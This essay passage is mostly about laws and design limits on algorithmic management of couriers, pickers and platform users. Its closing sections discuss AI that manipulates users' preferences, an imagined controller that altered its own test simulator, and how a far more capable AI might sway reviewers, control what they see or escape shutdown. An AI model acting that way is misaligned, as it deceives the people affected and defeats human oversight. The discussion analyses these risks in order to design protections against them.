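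A driver who loses an account because of five angry passengers could therefore explain the traffic to a person. But the app could instead leave the account open and offer the driver fewer jobs. The directive requires a human decision only if the harm is equivalent to a restriction or suspension, and a slow decline in offers might not count.

Platforms must also disclose the main factors in their automated decisions, how much each one matters, and how a worker's own behaviour affects the result. A driver who usually accepts airport trips for £8 could find out that the app uses this record to set pay. The directive doesn't forbid the app from continuing to offer that driver less than others.

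On the pace of work, the directive bans automated systems that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. The ban protects only employees and people the law treats as employees. A self-employed courier can demand an explanation of an automated decision about a delivery deadline, but has no right under this rule to a later one. Fines are also less certain. A company that breaks the rules on data, oversight and review can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, while each country sets its own penalties for undue pressure. The directive does make it easier to be recognised as an employee, because if the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the platform has to prove that the person isn't an employee.

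Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. Only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). A day before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Until their country acts, couriers generally can't use the directive in court against a private company.

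Platforms can also use subcontracting to escape the rules. The directive requires governments to give subcontracted workers the same protection as other platform workers, but largely lets governments decide how. The upper house of Germany's parliament has suggested requiring platforms to employ food couriers directly, and *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports the idea.

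### Employees in ordinary jobs

Warehouse pickers and shop assistants mostly have to rely on broader laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect them. This right has exceptions, such as when a contract makes such a decision necessary, but the person can usually still ask for a human to intervene.

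Courts have been wary of companies that add a human to automated decisions just for show. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals was little more than symbolic. The EU's highest court ruled the same year that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

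The GDPR is much weaker on working conditions. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets and unfair schedules. Workers may also become less able to use it to find out what data is held about them. Uber drivers have used their right to see their personal data to defend their rights at work. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would weaken workers' data rights, according to a trade union institute's study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

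The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when employers use it to recruit, promote, dismiss or evaluate people, or to assign tasks according to their behaviour or traits. Employers will have to arrange competent human oversight and tell workers about such systems before using them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Even then, they won't cover much of the software used to manage workers, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. That probably excludes a scanner that compares each gap between scans with 1.25 seconds.

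The EU AI Act's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from the face, voice or body, but not from written text. On that reading, an EU call centre may not use AI to judge an agent's mood from tone of voice, but the ban does not cover software that looks for discontent in employees' emails.

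The proposed Quality Jobs Act could close some of these gaps. As of 9 December 2026, the Commission had not yet adopted it but planned to do so on 15 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*). Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the proposal. Leaked drafts would ban employers from using AI on brain data to assess workers' mental abilities or monitor their mental state, with possible exceptions for safety. They would also require governments to ensure that employers use algorithmic management proportionately. Euronews' *'You're fired!' EU moves to ban algorithmic sacking* (2026) describes a draft that bans dismissal by algorithm and lets unions request reviews of flawed systems, with compensation for harm.

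Politico saw three drafts of the law, and they differ. 凤凰网's *欧盟拟立法限制AI处理员工脑数据，防范职场脑力监控* (2026), a Chinese summary of Politico's reporting, mentions the rule that a person must decide on dismissal and discipline, but only when describing one of the drafts. On 7 December, Europe's trade union confederation asked for a delay until the law lived up to its name. For most workers, the word "proportionate" will probably matter more than the ban on brain monitoring, because far more employers set targets than monitor brain activity.

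### Quotas, signatures and delivery times

American states have come closest to regulating pace. A California law in force since 2022 requires large warehouse employers to give workers their quotas in writing, and forbids any quota that stops them from taking breaks or using the toilet. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for not disclosing quotas at two warehouses. Amazon disputed the fines and said it had no fixed quotas, because it assessed workers partly against their colleagues. The regulator replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. If the slowest tenth of workers get a warning, for example, the employer cannot state the required speed in advance, and it rises whenever the other workers speed up.

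SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes a California law, signed on 30 September 2026 and in force from 1 July 2027, that forbids employers to discipline or fire anyone solely on the basis of an automated system. Employers who rely primarily on such a system must first have a person corroborate its output. From January 2027, a companion law bans AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects neural data, except for safety monitoring. Neither law changes the targets on which the software bases its warnings.

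The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted the first binding global treaty on gig work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, as described in Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The treaty deals with pay, safety, algorithmic management and correct classification. Human Rights Watch notes that it includes online work such as data labelling and reaches the informal economy. It covers a much wider population than the EU directive, but binds only countries that ratify it.

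China has directly regulated the algorithms that delivery platforms use. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders who hurried to avoid penalties had produced data showing that faster deliveries were possible. In 2021 regulators told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders, but to choose a middle value and relax delivery times. Since March 2022, rules have required platforms to protect riders' pay and rest when they design such algorithms. In late 2024 the internet regulator began a campaign that partly targeted delivery times.

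A platform that sets its time limit at a middle value could still squeeze its riders a little more each month if it uses the average rather than the median. Suppose five riders take 24, 27, 30, 33 and 36 minutes. The median, the time of the rider in the middle, is 30, and so is the average. If the two slowest riders speed up to meet a 30-minute limit, the median stays at 30 but the average falls to 28.2. If the platform keeps resetting the limit to the average and the slower riders keep speeding up to meet it, the limit will gradually approach the fastest rider's 24 minutes.

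### Does it help to have a person check?

Most of these laws depend on someone noticing when the software is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, very experienced readers gave the correct rating about 82 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, and inexperienced readers were correct only 20 per cent of the time. The radiologists were examining the image itself, while a supervisor who approves a dismissal may see only a score.

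Some reviewers barely look at the cases they decide. ProPublica reported in 2023 that, over two months, doctors at the American insurer Cigna had turned down more than 300,000 claims that a program had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. In Amazon's French warehouses, a worker who scanned two items 1.2 seconds apart would have triggered an error signal, on the grounds that the worker had probably not looked at them.

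Reviewers get better results when they have information the program lacks. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had caused some risk scores to be displayed incorrectly. They reported that staff, who had heard the caller's account and could search the family's records, were less likely to follow the wrong scores. By contrast, the hiring managers who often overruled a job test made worse choices, so letting people override software doesn't always improve its decisions.

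Suppose an app deactivates 1,000 drivers, 200 of them wrongly. A reviewer who sees only the scores and reverses 5 per cent of the decisions at random would, on average, reinstate ten of the wrongly deactivated drivers and 40 who broke the rules. A reviewer who spends ten minutes talking to each driver might reinstate 150 of the 200, but the calls would take 167 hours. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third had lost access to an account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. This suggests that reviewers would have many errors to find, though clearing workers afterwards doesn't make up for the weeks they went without income.

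Reviewers also need to be able to disagree safely. A supervisor who has to explain overrides but not approvals will soon approve almost everything. At Gap, head office dismissed managers' objections to its schedules as emotional. The EU directive protects reviewers from punishment, but SmarterArticles raises a fair doubt about California's law, because a reviewer who checks the software against its own numbers may have no basis for disagreeing.

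Airports test whether security staff are paying attention by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. A labour inspector could similarly test the people who review a company's proposed dismissals, by inserting false records and counting how many they catch. But even a reviewer who caught every false record would not prevent the harm from a bad target. If a warehouse picker really was below the required pace for a month, the record is accurate, and the reviewer will confirm the dismissal even if that pace was unreasonable.

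### Consulting workers in advance

Workers can influence the target itself if the employer asks them before buying or changing the software. For example, pickers could point out that a target of items per hour leaves out the work of repacking broken boxes. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality.

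This is encouraging, because employers often fear that they will lose the gains if they consult workers. But the experiment covered only three firms, and Germany is an unusually favourable place to try consultation. Elected works councils there have a legal say over whether firms introduce technology that monitors staff, so managers are used to taking objections seriously. Aloisi and De Stefano want collective bargaining, because they think hearing about a system shortly before it is installed gives workers no real influence. The experiment supports consultation but doesn't show what bargaining would add.

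The EU directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated management. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert. An expert could help a good deal with a pay formula that few couriers could analyse on their own.

### Floors and penalties

An engineer can protect rest in two ways. A penalty subtracts something from the software's score when it cuts rest, while a floor forbids it to cut rest below a set amount. Suppose a picker's eight-hour shift includes 60 minutes of rest. Each extra minute of work is worth v pence to the company, and each minute of lost rest costs the software a penalty of p pence. If the software leaves the picker r minutes of rest, its score is

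v(480 − r) − p(60 − r).

Cutting one more minute of rest changes the score by v − p, so the software keeps all the rest time if p is larger than v and removes all of it if v is larger. The table shows how many minutes of rest remain.

| Value of a minute's work | Penalty of 40p | Penalty of 60p | Floor of 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30p (quiet week) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50p (ordinary week) | 0 | 60 | 60 |
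| 80p (before Christmas) | 0 | 0 | 60 |

If cutting rest only incurs a penalty, the picker loses rest in the busiest weeks, which is probably when it matters most. A penalty that rose steeply as rest disappeared would work better, but a large enough rush would still outweigh it unless the penalty had no limit, which would make it equivalent to a guaranteed minimum of rest.

EU rules on working time give employees 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24 and limit the average working week to 48 hours, subject to some exceptions. A rota program has to follow these rules however much money it could save by breaking them. But the rules don't limit the pace of work. If the picker gets an hour's rest in an eight-hour shift, software set to get the same 800 items can raise the target from 100 an hour to about 114. Rules on minimum rest therefore need to be combined with a maximum pace. For pickers,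 the threshold for back injuries that Amazon's own researchers estimated could be a starting point.

Floors can be expensive. Requiring unbroken shifts of at least seven hours would spare Ana the gap in her day without cutting her pay, but the sandwich shop would pay £216 more in wages a day. It might close in the afternoon instead, or shut permanently. A floor also gives the software no reason to offer more than the minimum, so penalties are still useful above it. For example, they can discourage unnecessary walking, where no particular distance is clearly too far.

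### Keeping a system from changing its users

Feeds and chatbots need different limits, because their users may not notice the harm or object to it. One option is to shorten the system's planning horizon, so that it no longer counts the extra viewing an app would eventually get from hooking someone. This doesn't stop quick deception, and it can make the system more likely to choose clickbait.

A system given a short planning horizon can also come to act as if it had a longer one, without anyone deliberately extending it. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues showed in small simulations that systems trained to maximise only immediate reward could still learn to influence their users when an outer process repeatedly compared several versions and copied the most successful. A company that compares versions of its feed every month and copies the best may favour those that made users easier to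 please over the previous month, even if each version plans only a day ahead.

Another option is to penalise preference shifts directly. In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict how a recommender would change its users, and penalised changes that went too far beyond a baseline they considered safe. The recommender still attracted engagement from simulated users while avoiding manipulative behaviour. Nobody knows how well this would work on real people, whose preferences are much harder to measure. Somebody also has to choose the baseline, and a strict one would penalise even beneficial changes, such as those a good teacher brings about in students.

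A large enough gain can outweigh this penalty, just as it can outweigh the rest penalty. Suppose again that hooking a viewer loses the video app 200 minutes at first and then gains it ten a day, for a net gain of 3,450 over a year. A penalty of 4,000 minutes would deter it, but if better videos raised the daily gain to twelve minutes, hooking would gain 4,180 over the year and be worthwhile again. A floor is hard to define here, since it isn't clear how much change in a person would be too much.

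Making it easy to leave is the simplest protection, and it helps workers as well as users. Suppose a driver with an excellent rating would earn £600 less while building up a new one on another app. The current app could then cut the driver's pay by up to about £11.50 a week for a year before the driver would gain by leaving. If the driver could take the rating along and the cost of switching fell to £100, the limit would be about £1.90 a week. The EU directive gives platform workers the right to move their ratings, including by direct transfer to another company on request. This right could backfire if companies began to demand the old ratings and treated a refusal as a bad sign, as employers in *Manna* might have done. The option to leave is also little use to someone whose beliefs or tastes the system has already changed, because that person may not want to leave.

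### Which limits would hold against a far more capable AI?

All these limits depend on someone willing and able to enforce them. The owner may be unwilling, and an AI far more capable than people might evade the limits even if the owner is willing.

| Limit | If the owner doesn't cooperate | If the AI is far more capable than people |
|---|---|---|
| Legal bans and fines | They work where inspectors can detect breaches | They affect the owner but don't directly control the AI |
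| Human review | It can become a signature | The AI may persuade the reviewer or control what the reviewer sees |
| Floors in the software | The owner can remove them | They hold if the AI can't alter the code or the measurements |
| Short horizon | The owner can lengthen it | It removes much of the reason for slow manipulation, if training really produced it |
| Penalty for shifting preferences | The owner can reduce it | The AI may find changes that the measure misses |
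| Easy exit | The owner can obstruct it | It holds while people have an alternative that the AI doesn't control |

Floors are among the more promising limits because engineers can enforce some of them outside the AI. A warehouse could fit its scanners with a separate timer that switches them off during breaks. An AI that couldn't control the timer couldn't keep the scanners on, whatever its objective. It could still tell people to work without scanners, or count time spent waiting at a jammed conveyor as rest, much as Marklund and colleagues' imagined grid controller altered the simulator that tested it. Someone would therefore have to keep comparing the records with what the pickers did.

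None of this would restrain an AI too powerful for anyone to correct, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. People would have to act before it gained that power, by limiting what it could control and keeping a reliable way to shut it down.

The legal limits are more useful against gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence while AI does what its owners want. A law that allows only people to dismiss staff would still apply if AI became much better at judging them, and would oblige companies to keep some human decision-makers. Competition would make the law costly, since companies in countries without it might run their warehouses more cheaply. The ILO treaty could reduce that pressure for platform work if enough countries ratify and enforce it.
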